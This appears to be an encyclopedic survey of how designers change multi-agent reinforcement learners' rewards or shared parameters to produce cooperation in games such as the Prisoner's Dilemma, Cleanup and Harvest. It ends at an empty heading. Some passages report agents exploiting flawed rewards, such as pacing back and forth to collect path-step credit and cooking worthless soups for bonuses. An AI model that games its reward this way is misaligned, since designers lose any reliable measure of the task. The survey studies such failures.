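# Central interventions that change learning agents' rewards, information or parameters to produce cooperation

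## Why learning agents fail to cooperate, and what a central designer can change

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, such as trading programs in one market or robots in one warehouse. When each agent learns only from its own successes and failures, the group often settles into behaviour that leaves every member worse off than it could be. In a central intervention, one party, usually the system's designer, tries to prevent this by changing what the agents learn from.

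In the single-agent case, the agent observes the state of its environment at each step and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent learns by adjusting its policy in small steps to raise the expected return. Policy gradient methods, a common family, do this by making an action more probable when high returns tend to follow it.

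Modelling several agents requires a larger model, the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each agent. Each agent's reward can depend on what all the others do. If the reward functions are identical, the agents are a team; if they always sum to zero, one agent's gain is another's loss. Problems of cooperation between self-interested agents arise in the wide range of games between these extremes, which Du and colleagues call the mixed-motive setting.

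When several agents interact, "the best policy" has no clear meaning, because what is best for one agent depends on the policies of the others. The usual substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) puts this in terms of learning. If all the other policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and at a Nash equilibrium its policy already solves that problem. An equilibrium need not be good for the group, or even for any one of its members.

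### The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), each agent receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. Welfare, the sum of the two rewards, is 6 under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection. Yet mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because an agent always earns more by defecting: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

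Two differences between payoffs can give an agent a reason to defect. Greed is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, 4 minus 3. Fear is what it loses by cooperating with a defector, 1 minus 0. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organizations, uses the terms strictly for these payoff differences, not for emotions, and the same sense applies to learning agents. A social dilemma needs only one of the two to be positive, so long as mutual cooperation still beats the alternatives. For example, Chicken has only greed and Stag Hunt has only fear.

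| Game | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 each | 4 | 1 | 0 each | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight wins if the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both, so an agent that expects the other to defect does better to cooperate by swerving. The game has two equilibria without randomisation, and in each of them one agent swerves and the other takes advantage by going straight. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but a worse one, and the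 difficulty is getting the agents from there to mutual cooperation.

### Why agents that follow their own reward learn to defect

Suppose the other agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q on average, and defecting earns 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, which is exactly 1 more whatever q is. An agent that tries both actions many times will learn this difference from its rewards and defect more often. The other agent does the same. As both defect more often, both of their returns fall, but defecting still earns each agent 1 more than cooperating would, so neither agent's experience leads it back to cooperation. When both occasionally happen to cooperate, they receive 3 each, but either would have received 4 by defecting.

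Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, ran this process with two learners, each with a single adjustable number that set its probability of cooperating. Both began at 25 per cent. After 4,000 episodes, the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004 per cent, and average welfare was 2.02 out of a possible 6. The learners had access to the exact values of their choices, so bad luck or poor exploration cannot explain the result. Mutual defection resulted from each learner correctly optimising its own reward.

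Learning agents fail to cooperate in Stag Hunt for a different reason. With the payoffs in the table, if the other agent cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 4q and defecting earns 1 + 2q, so cooperation is better only if the other agent cooperates more than half the time. Baumann and colleagues used slightly different payoffs with the same threshold. Their learners started out cooperating 25 per cent of the time, below the threshold, and ended up defecting almost as completely as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The starting point matters because one agent's best choice changes as the other learns. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment is sound only while their policies stay the same, and those policies change when all the agents train at once.

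More capable agents also defect in one-shot social dilemmas. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent large language models, some built for extended reasoning and some not, on four social dilemmas. When each game was played once and without modification, all six models defected throughout. They reached defection by reasoning, without learning during play, while simpler agents reach it by trial and error.

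When the game is repeated, an agent can respond to what its partner did in the previous round, which changes the incentive to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, show that cooperating more raises an agent's own long-run payoff when its partner is sufficiently reciprocal. The partner's probability of cooperating must be higher after the agent cooperates than after it defects, by more than the ratio of cost to benefit, which is one third here.

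Whether selfish learners keep enough reciprocity to cooperate can depend on how much their learning rates vary. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 such learners with a cost-benefit ratio of one half. The population ended in unconditional defection when all had the same learning rate, but reached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections, when the rates varied widely. This happened because the slow learners stayed reciprocal while the others were becoming less so. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that agents can sustain cooperation when they draw on experience, but that defection prevails when they ignore it or become short-sighted. Independent learning therefore usually leads to defection, but defection is certain only under narrower conditions, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which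 future rewards play no role.

### Escape Room and Cleanup

A two-by-two table treats cooperation as a single choice. In most real settings, cooperating takes many steps, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Leibo and colleagues therefore extended social dilemmas to Markov games. They classify whole policies as cooperative or defecting, play them against each other, and check whether the resulting returns satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma. Researchers studying central intervention repeatedly use two such games as tests.

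*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced a game called Escape Room. N agents start in a room with a lever and a door, and the door opens only if at least M of them pull the lever, where M is less than N. An agent that goes through the open door receives a reward of 10, and the episode ends. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever or for making any move while too few agents are at the lever, and loses nothing for staying put. If nobody gets out, the episode ends after five steps.

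Each agent has an incentive to leave the lever to others, because an agent at the lever loses 1 whether or not the door opens, and only those who walk out gain. Yang and colleagues found that independent policy gradient agents either stayed at the start or headed for a closed door, and their total reward was negative. When there are five agents and two are needed at the lever, the best possible total is 28, because three agents gain 10 each by leaving and two lose 1 each at the lever. *IQ-Flow* (2023), a paper on designing incentives for such agents, also shows independent learners doing poorly in this version.

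In Escape Room, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the group does best when agents take unequal roles. If every agent pulls the lever, nobody leaves. Unless somebody compensates them, the agents at the lever finish worse off than if they had never moved.

Cleanup is larger and closer to a video game. In the version that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, five agents move around a grid, each seeing only the part around it, and receive a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples grow in a field, while waste builds up in a body of water elsewhere on the map. As waste accumulates, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Each episode begins just past that point, so no apples grow until an agent cleans up waste.

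An agent earns no reward for cleaning the water. Cleaning later produces apples that any agent may pick, but an agent busy cleaning is not in the field when they appear. Each agent does best by harvesting while others clean, but if every agent does this, there are no apples to harvest. Hughes and colleagues measured the temptation to defect by fixing how many of the other agents cooperate, then comparing what the remaining agent earns by cooperating and by defecting. In such a group, greed means that defecting earns more reward when many others cooperate, and fear means that it earns more when few do.

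Ordinary learners failed to find good outcomes for the group in that five-agent game. Yang and colleagues used two much smaller maps with two agents. Independent learners discovered cleaning on these maps, but then both went after the apples instead of dividing the work. Scores from different versions of Cleanup are therefore not comparable, and a poor score can result either from agents neglecting the river or from agents competing for apples.

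### What a designer can change, when, and for whose agents

A designer who wants a different result can alter the agents' rewards, their information or their parameters.

Changing rewards is the most direct intervention. The environment still produces each agent's own reward, but the agent trains on a shaped reward, which is its own reward plus or minus an amount set by the designer. A fine of 2 for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma cuts the lone defector's payoff from 4 to 2 and the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to −1. Greed and fear both become −1, and the same learning process now produces cooperation instead of defection.

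A designer can change what agents observe without changing their rewards, for instance by sending them recommendations or showing them a partner's record. This has little effect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting gives an agent a reward 1 higher whatever the other does, so knowing the other's action doesn't change the best choice. In Chicken, the best action depends on what the other agent does, so a signal that advises one to yield and the other to go can help them avoid a crash.

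Parameters are the weights of the neural network that computes an agent's policy. Under parameter sharing, several agents use the same weights, so each agent's experience changes how all of them behave.

The effect of an intervention depends on when it is applied as much as on what it changes. Some interventions are used only in training, where the designer shapes the rewards, freezes the finished policies and withdraws. Others, such as a permanent system of fines, continue while the agents act. The difference matters most when agents keep learning after the designer has left. Baumann and colleagues trained pairs of learners with a planner, a central party that handed out rewards and punishments, and then continued training for 4,000 episodes without it. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 98.7 per cent to 0.48 per cent. In Stag Hunt it stayed above 99 per cent, because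 cooperation in that game is an equilibrium that needs no support once the agents have reached it. In Chicken it was about 54 per cent and varied widely between runs.

Who owns the agents also matters. A company that runs every robot in its warehouse can give them any reward it likes, so a dilemma among them is in a sense its own doing. The company may still have a practical reason to use individual rewards, which can create such a dilemma. Du and colleagues explain that a single reward for the whole team does not show which agent earned it, and that individual rewards are easier to learn from.

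Cooperation is harder to produce when the agents have several owners. Yang and colleagues note that self-interested parties may decline to train on a global reward, and Tewolde and colleagues make a similar objection to relying on each provider or user to make its own model cooperative. A designer may control the marketplace or platform where the agents meet, but not the agents, and any attempt to modify them directly raises the question of whose goals they should serve.

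Researchers have responded to this problem in different ways. One approach is to train every agent towards a shared goal, which removes the conflict of interest. Another leaves the agents self-interested and has a planner reward cooperation and penalise defection until cooperating earns each agent more. A less intrusive planner only gives advice, which each agent has reason to follow for the sake of its own reward. Contracts and mediators offer the agents binding arrangements that any of them may refuse. The designer can also leave the dilemma unchanged and rely on agents that learn reciprocity, cooperating only with those that cooperate.

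## The case for training agents towards a shared goal

The case for building cooperation into the reward is strongest when one developer trains every agent. Researchers who favour this approach treat a social dilemma among those agents as a design error, which the developer can correct by training them towards a shared goal.

The simplest correction is a team reward, which trains every agent on welfare, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, each agent then receives 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 2 to an agent's shaped reward whatever its partner does, so greed and fear both become −2 and learning leads to cooperation. The agents don't need to remember past rounds or face a threat of punishment.

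The gains can be large in richer games too. In Harvest, a relative of Cleanup, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) trained groups of five agents on this game. Selfish agents picked the map bare and gathered about 200 apples per episode. Agents that maximised the group's total learned to leave some apples unpicked and gathered more than 800. A simpler version that trained each agent on the summed reward did even better.

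### How much weight on the other agent's reward is enough

A developer can also choose a reward between the selfish one and the team reward by training an agent on its own reward plus a weight w times its partner's, rᵢ + w·rⱼ. The agent is selfish when w = 0 and has the team reward when w = 1. The table applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Outcome for the agent | Own reward | Partner's reward | Shaped reward | Shaped reward at w = 1/2 |
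|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3w | 4.5 |
| Agent defects alone | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent cooperates alone | 0 | 4 | 4w | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + w | 1.5 |

Cooperating is better than defecting when 3 + 3w > 4 if the partner cooperates, and when 4w > 1 + w if the partner defects. Both inequalities reduce to w > 1/3, so above that weight cooperation is a dominant strategy, the agent's best choice whatever its partner does. The threshold is what the agent gives up by cooperating, 1, divided by what its partner gains, 3. Wolfe and Plotkin's condition for reciprocity in repeated games has the same threshold, but here the agent doesn't need its partner to reciprocate. A developer would still want some margin above one third, because at w = 0.4 cooperating is worth only 0.2 more than defecting, and a learner with noisy rewards may take a long time to learn the difference.

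Chicken and Stag Hunt need a higher weight, w > 1/2, even though they are milder dilemmas. When an agent has a reason to defect in these games, cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by only 2.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation is still dominant. Each agent passes the rest to the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the limit is 3/4. If an agent keeps 3/4 of its own reward and receives 1/4 of its partner's reward, it values its partner's reward one third as much as its own, which is the w = 1/3 threshold again. In Chicken and Stag Hunt the limit is 2/3. Willis and colleagues have in mind independent agents that sign a binding agreement, but a developer who trains all the agents can impose the same split directly.

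The share of its own reward that each agent can keep falls as the group grows. Suppose that cooperating still costs 1 and its benefit of 3 is spread evenly over all the other agents. In a group of n agents, each can then keep at most 3/(n + 2) of its reward, which is 3/5 with three agents, 1/4 with ten and about 3 per cent with a hundred. At this limit, each agent gives every other agent's reward one third of the weight it gives its own, whatever the group's size. A larger group has more other agents, so an agent in a large group learns almost entirely from what happens to others.

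Agents can keep more of their own reward if the developer knows who affects whom. If the agents form a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, each can keep three quarters of its reward and give the rest to the neighbour it depends on, however large the ring is. Willis and colleagues use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the least demanding set of transfers for any payoff table. In an irregular three-player game, this raised the smallest share an agent keeps to 49 per cent, compared with 36 per cent under equal sharing. But the method needs the full payoff table, which Cleanup does not have, and its running time roughly tripled with each added player, reaching 86 seconds for 17 players.

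Sharing rewards equally also doesn't determine who takes which role in games where the group does best if agents take unequal roles. Willis and colleagues built a three-player game in which welfare is 7 if exactly two agents cooperate and 6 if all three do. Equal sharing makes the agents willing to cooperate, but because it treats them alike, it doesn't determine which of them should hold back. To make one division of roles dominant, the designer has to choose it in advance, and the smallest share an agent keeps drops to 3/11. Likewise, in Escape Room, a team reward makes every agent willing to pull the lever, but the agents still have to work out which two will do it.

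### Rewards that compare agents with one another

Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues adapted from behavioural economics, penalises unequal outcomes instead of adding the others' rewards. With N agents, agent i trains on

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N−1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(N−1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents. The α term lowers the agent's reward when others earn more than it does, and the β term when it earns more than others. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

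In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the β term reduces a lone defector's reward from 4 to 4 − 4β, which removes greed once β exceeds 1/4. Fear remains because a lone cooperator's reward falls from 0 to −4α, while mutual defection gives equal rewards and so incurs no penalty. Inequity aversion can therefore turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Placing a weight above 1/3 on the partner's reward removes that equilibrium.

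In a game with many steps, agents collect rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards at any single step would give mostly noise. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards count for less, eⱼ(t) = γλ·eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t), where λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. An apple counts in the comparison for many steps after an agent eats it, so the effect of even a small coefficient adds up. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

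In Cleanup, guilt raised both the group's return and the amount of cleaning, and envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt gave a small improvement when all five agents had it, while envy gave a much larger one even when only one agent had it. Agents in these games can fine each other with a beam, and an envious agent learns to fine those who over-harvest. Hughes and colleagues attribute much of the effect to timing. The damage from greedy harvesting appears long after the act, but the inequality appears at once, so the penalty comes soon after the behaviour that caused it.

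Social value orientation lets the developer choose what division of rewards each agent prefers. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) expresses the division as an angle, θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward). Each agent has a target angle θ* and trains on rᵢ − k·|θ* − θ|, where rᵢ is its own reward and k sets the strength of the preference. With a target of 0°, the agent prefers to have all the reward itself, with 45° it prefers equal shares, and with 90° it prefers all the reward to go to the others.

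McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. Each episode had five agents drawn at random from the population. For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, in which every agent had the same target, and 80 mixed ones, with targets scattered around an average between 15° and 75°. The table gives total return and equality, where an equality of 1 means all agents earned the same and 0 means one agent earned everything.

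| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists show a weakness of making every agent selfless. They earned far more in total than selfish agents, but most of them did the prosocial work while a few specialised in collecting the reward. Some agents have to eat the apples, even when every agent is rewarded for apples that others eat. Agents that had settled into one role kept it in whatever group they were placed, so they had not learned to both work and harvest.

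Median return, which a few high-earning agents cannot inflate, was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues credit diversity, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75° for comparison. At 45°, where both kinds exist, their returns were close and the uniform population was more equal in both games. When the average target was high, a wider spread of targets went with a higher median return in HarvestPatch, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. Part of the benefit may come from agents that are strongly prosocial but still give some weight to their own reward.

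Comparing rewards causes a different problem when agents start out unequal. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the convicted prisoner serves six years and the other serves one. If the convicted prisoner defects alone, he serves five years and the other serves three, so the gap shrinks from five years to two. Under inequity aversion, his envy penalty therefore falls from 5α to 2α, which gives him an extra reason to defect even though the penalty was meant to promote cooperation.

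Learning agents found similar ways to close the gap. Demir and colleagues ran Harvest with ten agents, half of which earned 0.5 per apple and half 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving. With social value orientation, they aimed the beam specifically at the high earners. In this version, the beam removes its target for 25 steps.

Demir and colleagues' remedy was to rescale each agent's running total to show where it lies between the lowest and highest values that agent has reached, and to compare only the rescaled figures. They also strengthen the social term for agents whose actions have more impact, and let agents rely on what they can see or learn from neighbours instead of on everyone's rewards. With these changes, the low earners no longer singled out the high earners. However, an agent that others have held back all along has a low maximum, so the rescaling can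 make it appear to be doing well. The designer also has to set the extra weights by hand.

### Which agent earned the team's reward

Every method that relies on the group's reward makes it harder for an agent to learn from experience. Under the team reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent receives 4 whether it cooperates with a defector or defects against a cooperator, so it has to average over many rounds to discover that cooperating helps. With a hundred agents, the effect of one agent's action is almost undetectable among the effects of the other ninety-nine.

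This is the credit assignment problem. One result is the lazy agent, which contributes little because it receives the shared reward anyway. Hughes and colleagues cite lazy agents as why simply optimising the group's reward does not work in games like theirs. But Ivanov and colleagues got their best Harvest results by optimising the group's reward, so how much the problem matters seems to depend on the game and the training set-up.

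David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's answer was the difference reward, which pays each agent for its own contribution to the group. If G is the group's reward, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with agent i taking a fixed default action).

The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so any change in that action changes Dᵢ by exactly as much as it changes G. The agent therefore can't raise its own reward at the group's expense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with defection as the default, a cooperator receives 6 − 4 = 2 if its partner cooperates and 4 − 2 = 2 if its partner defects. A defector always receives 0. Because the reward doesn't depend on the partner's action, a single round is enough to show that cooperating is better. However, the designer must be able to work out what G would have been if the agent had taken the default action. This is easy with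 a payoff table but may require a good simulator for larger problems.

An experiment in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) shows that results can depend heavily on which agent gets the reward. It used Overcooked, a simulated kitchen, in a layout where one chef must pass ingredients across a counter to the other. The chefs equally split a reward of 20 for each correct three-onion soup, so their basic interests already coincide. Because finished soups are rare early in training, the simulator also gives bonuses for useful steps, such as 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot. Each bonus goes to the chef who performs the step. The chef who supplies the ingredients can't reach the pot and gets no bonus for passing them across.

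The average return was 0.4 with individual bonuses and 65.6 when the chefs split the same bonuses equally. The designer's individual bonuses had created a conflict in a task that had none, which is the kind of error that advocates of shared goals have in mind.

Urgun and Gungor then had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, repair the reward code. The model worked from measurements of, for example, whether a candidate reward function rewarded a chef more for collecting a worthless soup than for standing still. The original bonuses did reward the worthless soup more, and in one set of tests the chefs delivered 407 soups, all of them worthless and 386 containing a single onion. Penalising such soups stopped the chefs from making them but did not lead to any good ones. The chefs cooperated only after the model added shared credit for placing ingredients.

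In new training runs, agents trained with the repaired reward achieved a return of 87.2, compared with 37.3 for a reward that the same language model wrote without the measurements. The repaired reward's lead over the simple equal split is less certain, because with five runs per condition the confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.8 to 50.3. The evidence that the division of credit matters is much stronger. When Urgun and Gungor kept the repaired reward's total unchanged but gave the acting chef all the placement credit, the return fell back to 0.4 and the supplier largely stopped supplying.

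### Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

Bonuses for intermediate steps are risky because agents may learn to collect the bonuses and neglect the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of bonus that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

whenever it moves from state s to state s′. If φ is higher nearer the goal, for example, the agent gains by approaching and loses by retreating.

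Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses are γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀), then γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁), and so on. When they are added up, every potential except the first and last cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses therefore shift every policy's return by the same amount and don't change which policy is best. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several agents in 2011. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the bonuses don't change an agent's best responses, so the Nash equilibria stay the same.

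For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't remove a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, the bonus is −φ(s₀) whether the agent cooperates or defects, so defecting still earns 1 more. A bonus that favoured cooperation would have to depend on how the round ended, so it would no longer cancel out.

This shaping can change how quickly agents learn and which equilibrium they reach. In a Stag Hunt that takes many steps, a bonus for approaching the stag can lead inexperienced hunters to try hunting together, and once they succeed neither has a reason to stop. In Cleanup, a potential that rises as the water gets cleaner can help agents discover cleaning, although each would still do best to leave it to the others.

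*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) automates the design of such bonuses. It trains a neural network to produce a reward at every step, using only comparisons of which stretches of behaviour earned more of the original reward. Abboud and Gal prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same if, with the other agents' policies fixed and no randomness in the environment, the new reward ranks every possible course of events in the same order as the original. A trained network only approximates that ranking, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its results.

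They tested it on agents that had to reach a series of goals on a crowded grid and received their accumulated reward only every 20 steps. With one version of the system, 16 agents collected 2,156 units of the original reward, compared with 1,307 with a hand-designed potential and 1,213 with no shaping. But these agents hardly ever reached their goals. The original reward gave them credit for each step onto a planned path, so they had learned to move back and forth to collect it repeatedly. More random exploration during training reduced the problem, and with 32 agents it raised the number of goals reached per step from 0.010 to 0.118. The system had reproduced the original reward's preferences, including this flaw. Preserving the equilibria is useful when a designer trusts the original rewards, but in a social dilemma those rewards cause the problem.

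### When the best total requires a sacrifice

A team reward depends only on the sum of the agents' rewards, and the highest total may leave one agent with nothing. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a modified Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 10, mutual defection gives each 5, and a lone defector gets 15 while its partner gets 0. One agent has a third action, Sacrifice, which gives its partner 21 and itself 0 whatever the partner does. An agent that maximises the total will choose Sacrifice, giving up its 10 to raise the total from 20 to 21.

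A smaller weight on the partner's reward avoids this. In this game cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by 5 and raises the partner's by 10, so the agent prefers it to defecting once the weight w exceeds 1/2. Against a cooperating partner, the sacrifice is worth 21w and cooperating is worth 10 + 10w, so the agent prefers the sacrifice only when w exceeds 10/11. Between those weights the agent will cooperate but won't give up its whole reward to raise the total by 1. Ivanov and colleagues tested simulated learners at intervals of 0.1 and found that they switched at slightly lower weights, cooperating from 0.4 and sacrificing from 0.9.

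This gives a developer a reason to use the smallest weight that resolves the dilemma, but in some cases any weight large enough to stop the agent defecting also makes it sacrifice itself. If the sacrifice gave the partner 40 instead of 21, for example, the agent would prefer it to cooperating at every weight above 1/3, but would prefer cooperating to defecting only above 1/2.

The same thing can happen in larger games. In Eldorado, a survival game in which two agents gather food and water and can rob each other, one type of learner trained on the pair's total reward settled into a pattern where one agent took all the resources and the other kept dying. Reducing the weight to 0.5 made the outcome fairer and also raised the total, because the learners no longer got stuck in that pattern. A different learning algorithm with the same goal never got stuck there, so the learning algorithm contributed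 to the unequal outcome as well as the objective. In Harvest, one set of agents shared the apples much more evenly at a weight of 0.9 than at 1, and gathered only slightly fewer.

Training can also maximise the reward of the worst-off agent instead of the total. In Eldorado this brought both agents close to the longest possible survival, and in Harvest it produced a more even division but slightly fewer apples. The calculation has to use each agent's expected long-run return, because requiring equality at every step penalises agents for taking turns. In Harvest, the methods that required equality at every step performed very poorly.

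Whether a sacrifice is a fault depends on who owns the agents. If one company owns both, a total of 21 is better than 20, whichever agent earns it. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a fully cooperative car would wait at a crossroads indefinitely if that reduced the average journey time, and its passengers would have reason to object. The case for a shared goal is also weaker when the agents meet others that the developer did not train. An agent for which cooperation is the dominant strategy will cooperate even with an outside agent that defects, earning 0 while the outside agent earns 4.

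## What sharing parameters does for cooperation, and what it does not

A developer who trains every agent can give them all the same neural network instead of changing their rewards. This is called parameter sharing, and developers often use it simply because it makes training more efficient. Whether agents with identical weights act as one and stop competing depends on how training changes those weights.

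### One network for many agents

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) compared three ways of training a group of agents. In centralised training, one controller receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's action, but the number of possible joint observations grows exponentially with the size of the group. In concurrent training, each agent has its own network and learns only from its own experience, so two hundred agents need two hundred networks and far more data. Under parameter sharing, all the agents use the same network, but each agent inputs its own observations. The learning algorithm updates that network using the observations, actions and rewards of every agent.

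Agents that share a network can still behave differently, because they observe different things. Gupta and colleagues also gave each agent its index number as an input. The network can then learn to send agent 1 left and agent 2 right even when both stand in the same place.

In one test, eight pursuers chased 30 evaders around a grid, and it took four pursuers to surround an evader. The shared network learned to divide the pursuers into teams of four. On a larger grid, the method trained 200 pursuers to hunt together when at least 16 had to reach the same cell. But in a task where walking robots carried a package together, performance fell as the number of robots grew, and policies trained with a few robots often failed with more.

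A shared network can also help agents understand one another. Agents with one network send and interpret signals using the same weights, while agents with separate networks may settle on different conventions, such as what a signal means or who gives way. In a 2016 study of agents that learn to communicate, Jakob Foerster and colleagues found that parameter sharing was crucial for reaching the best protocol.

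These are good reasons to share weights among agents that already have a common purpose, as the agents did in all of Gupta and colleagues' tasks. Their pursuers even learned faster when only those involved in a capture were rewarded for it, which was safe because no pursuer gained by letting another down. The results therefore don't show what a shared network learns when the agents' interests conflict.

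### Why shared weights do not create a shared goal

Suppose that an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. With payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, its expected reward is

1 + 3q − p.

If q stays fixed, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to p is −1, so following it lowers p. But if the two agents are identical, q always equals p, so the expected reward becomes 1 + 2p and its derivative is +2. Following this derivative would raise p until both agents always cooperated.

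The usual update for a shared network follows the first of the two derivatives, even though the second describes what will happen to the agents. Defecting earns 1 more on average than cooperating in the pooled experience, as it does in the experience of separate learners, so the algorithm makes defection more likely.

Suppose it lowers p from 0.5 to 0.4. Against an unchanged partner, the agent's expected reward would rise from 2 to 2.1. But the partner uses the same network and now also cooperates 40 per cent of the time, so the expected reward falls to 1.8. The next batch of experience still favours defection, and the process continues until both agents always defect.

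Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*. Let V(π₁, π₂) be the expected return of an agent picked at random when it uses policy π₁ and all the others use π₂. The standard policy gradient for a shared network is the derivative of V with respect to π₁ alone, evaluated at π₁ = π₂. Each update is therefore equivalent, on average, to picking one agent at random, improving its own return while the others' policies stay fixed, and then giving the new policy to every agent.

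If this process settles, it reaches what Vadori and colleagues call a shared equilibrium, a policy that no agent could improve on for itself while all the others use it. They compare this to submitting a chess program without knowing whether it will play white or black. The program has to play both sides well, but it doesn't have to help its opponent.

The proof that such updates reach an equilibrium also assumes extended transitivity, which means that some bounded measure of skill rises whenever a policy gains an advantage over copies of its predecessor. The Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies this condition, with the probability of defecting as the skill. A policy that defects more always earns more against the old policy, so repeated improvement leads to mutual defection.

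To follow the second derivative, the algorithm would have to credit each agent's action with its effect on the partner's reward as well as on the agent's own. The team reward does this, even when the agents have separate networks. A developer can therefore decide whether agents share parameters independently of whether they share rewards. For example, *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for social dilemmas, includes agents trained on individual rewards with and without parameter sharing, and agents trained on a common reward.

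In Chicken, sharing weights can rule out the equilibria that separate learners would reach. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent does better to swerve if its partner swerves less than half the time, and to go straight if its partner swerves more often than that. Two separate networks can settle into opposite roles, with one agent earning 4 and the other 1. A shared network without labels settles on swerving half the time, so a quarter of the encounters end in a crash and each agent earns 2 on average. The pair then earns 4 in total, compared with 5 in opposite roles and 6 if both always swerved.

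### When all agents receive the same payoff

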